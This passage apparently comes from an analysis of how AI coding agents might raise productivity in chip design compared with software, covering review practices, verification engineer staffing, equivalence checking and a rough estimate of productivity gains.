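Mistakes also cost more in chip design. Sumner could repair 19 faults with software updates, but one comparable fault in a manufactured chip might require a respin. The software company coped with extra code by letting almost a third of changes through without human review, and a chip company therefore has less room to do the same.

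Chip teams have more people to check the code than software teams do. Software developers mostly review each other's work, whereas the average ASIC project in 2024 had about 14 verification engineers for 12 designers. These engineers check the design independently, but extra code adds to their work. If the designers produced 1.5 times as much new code and each piece needed as much verification as before, the project would need 21 verification engineers instead of 14.

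Chip engineers also have stronger automatic checks than most programmers. Sumner needed a million test checks to gain confidence that two versions of Bun behaved alike, and the checks still missed 19 differences. When a change to RTL code is meant to preserve its behaviour, an equivalence checker can often prove that it does. Agents could therefore take over translation, clean-up and some timing repairs in chip design with less risk than in software. New functions are harder, because an engineer first has to define the correct behaviour in a reference model or a set of assertions.

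These differences make it unwise to apply the software figures directly, but a rough calculation shows how much depends on verification. If AI made design work 1.46 times as fast, the exact figure behind He and colleagues' estimate, and left verification unchanged, the average ASIC team of 2022 would become about 9% more productive. If AI also sped up verification by the same factor, the gain would be 46%.
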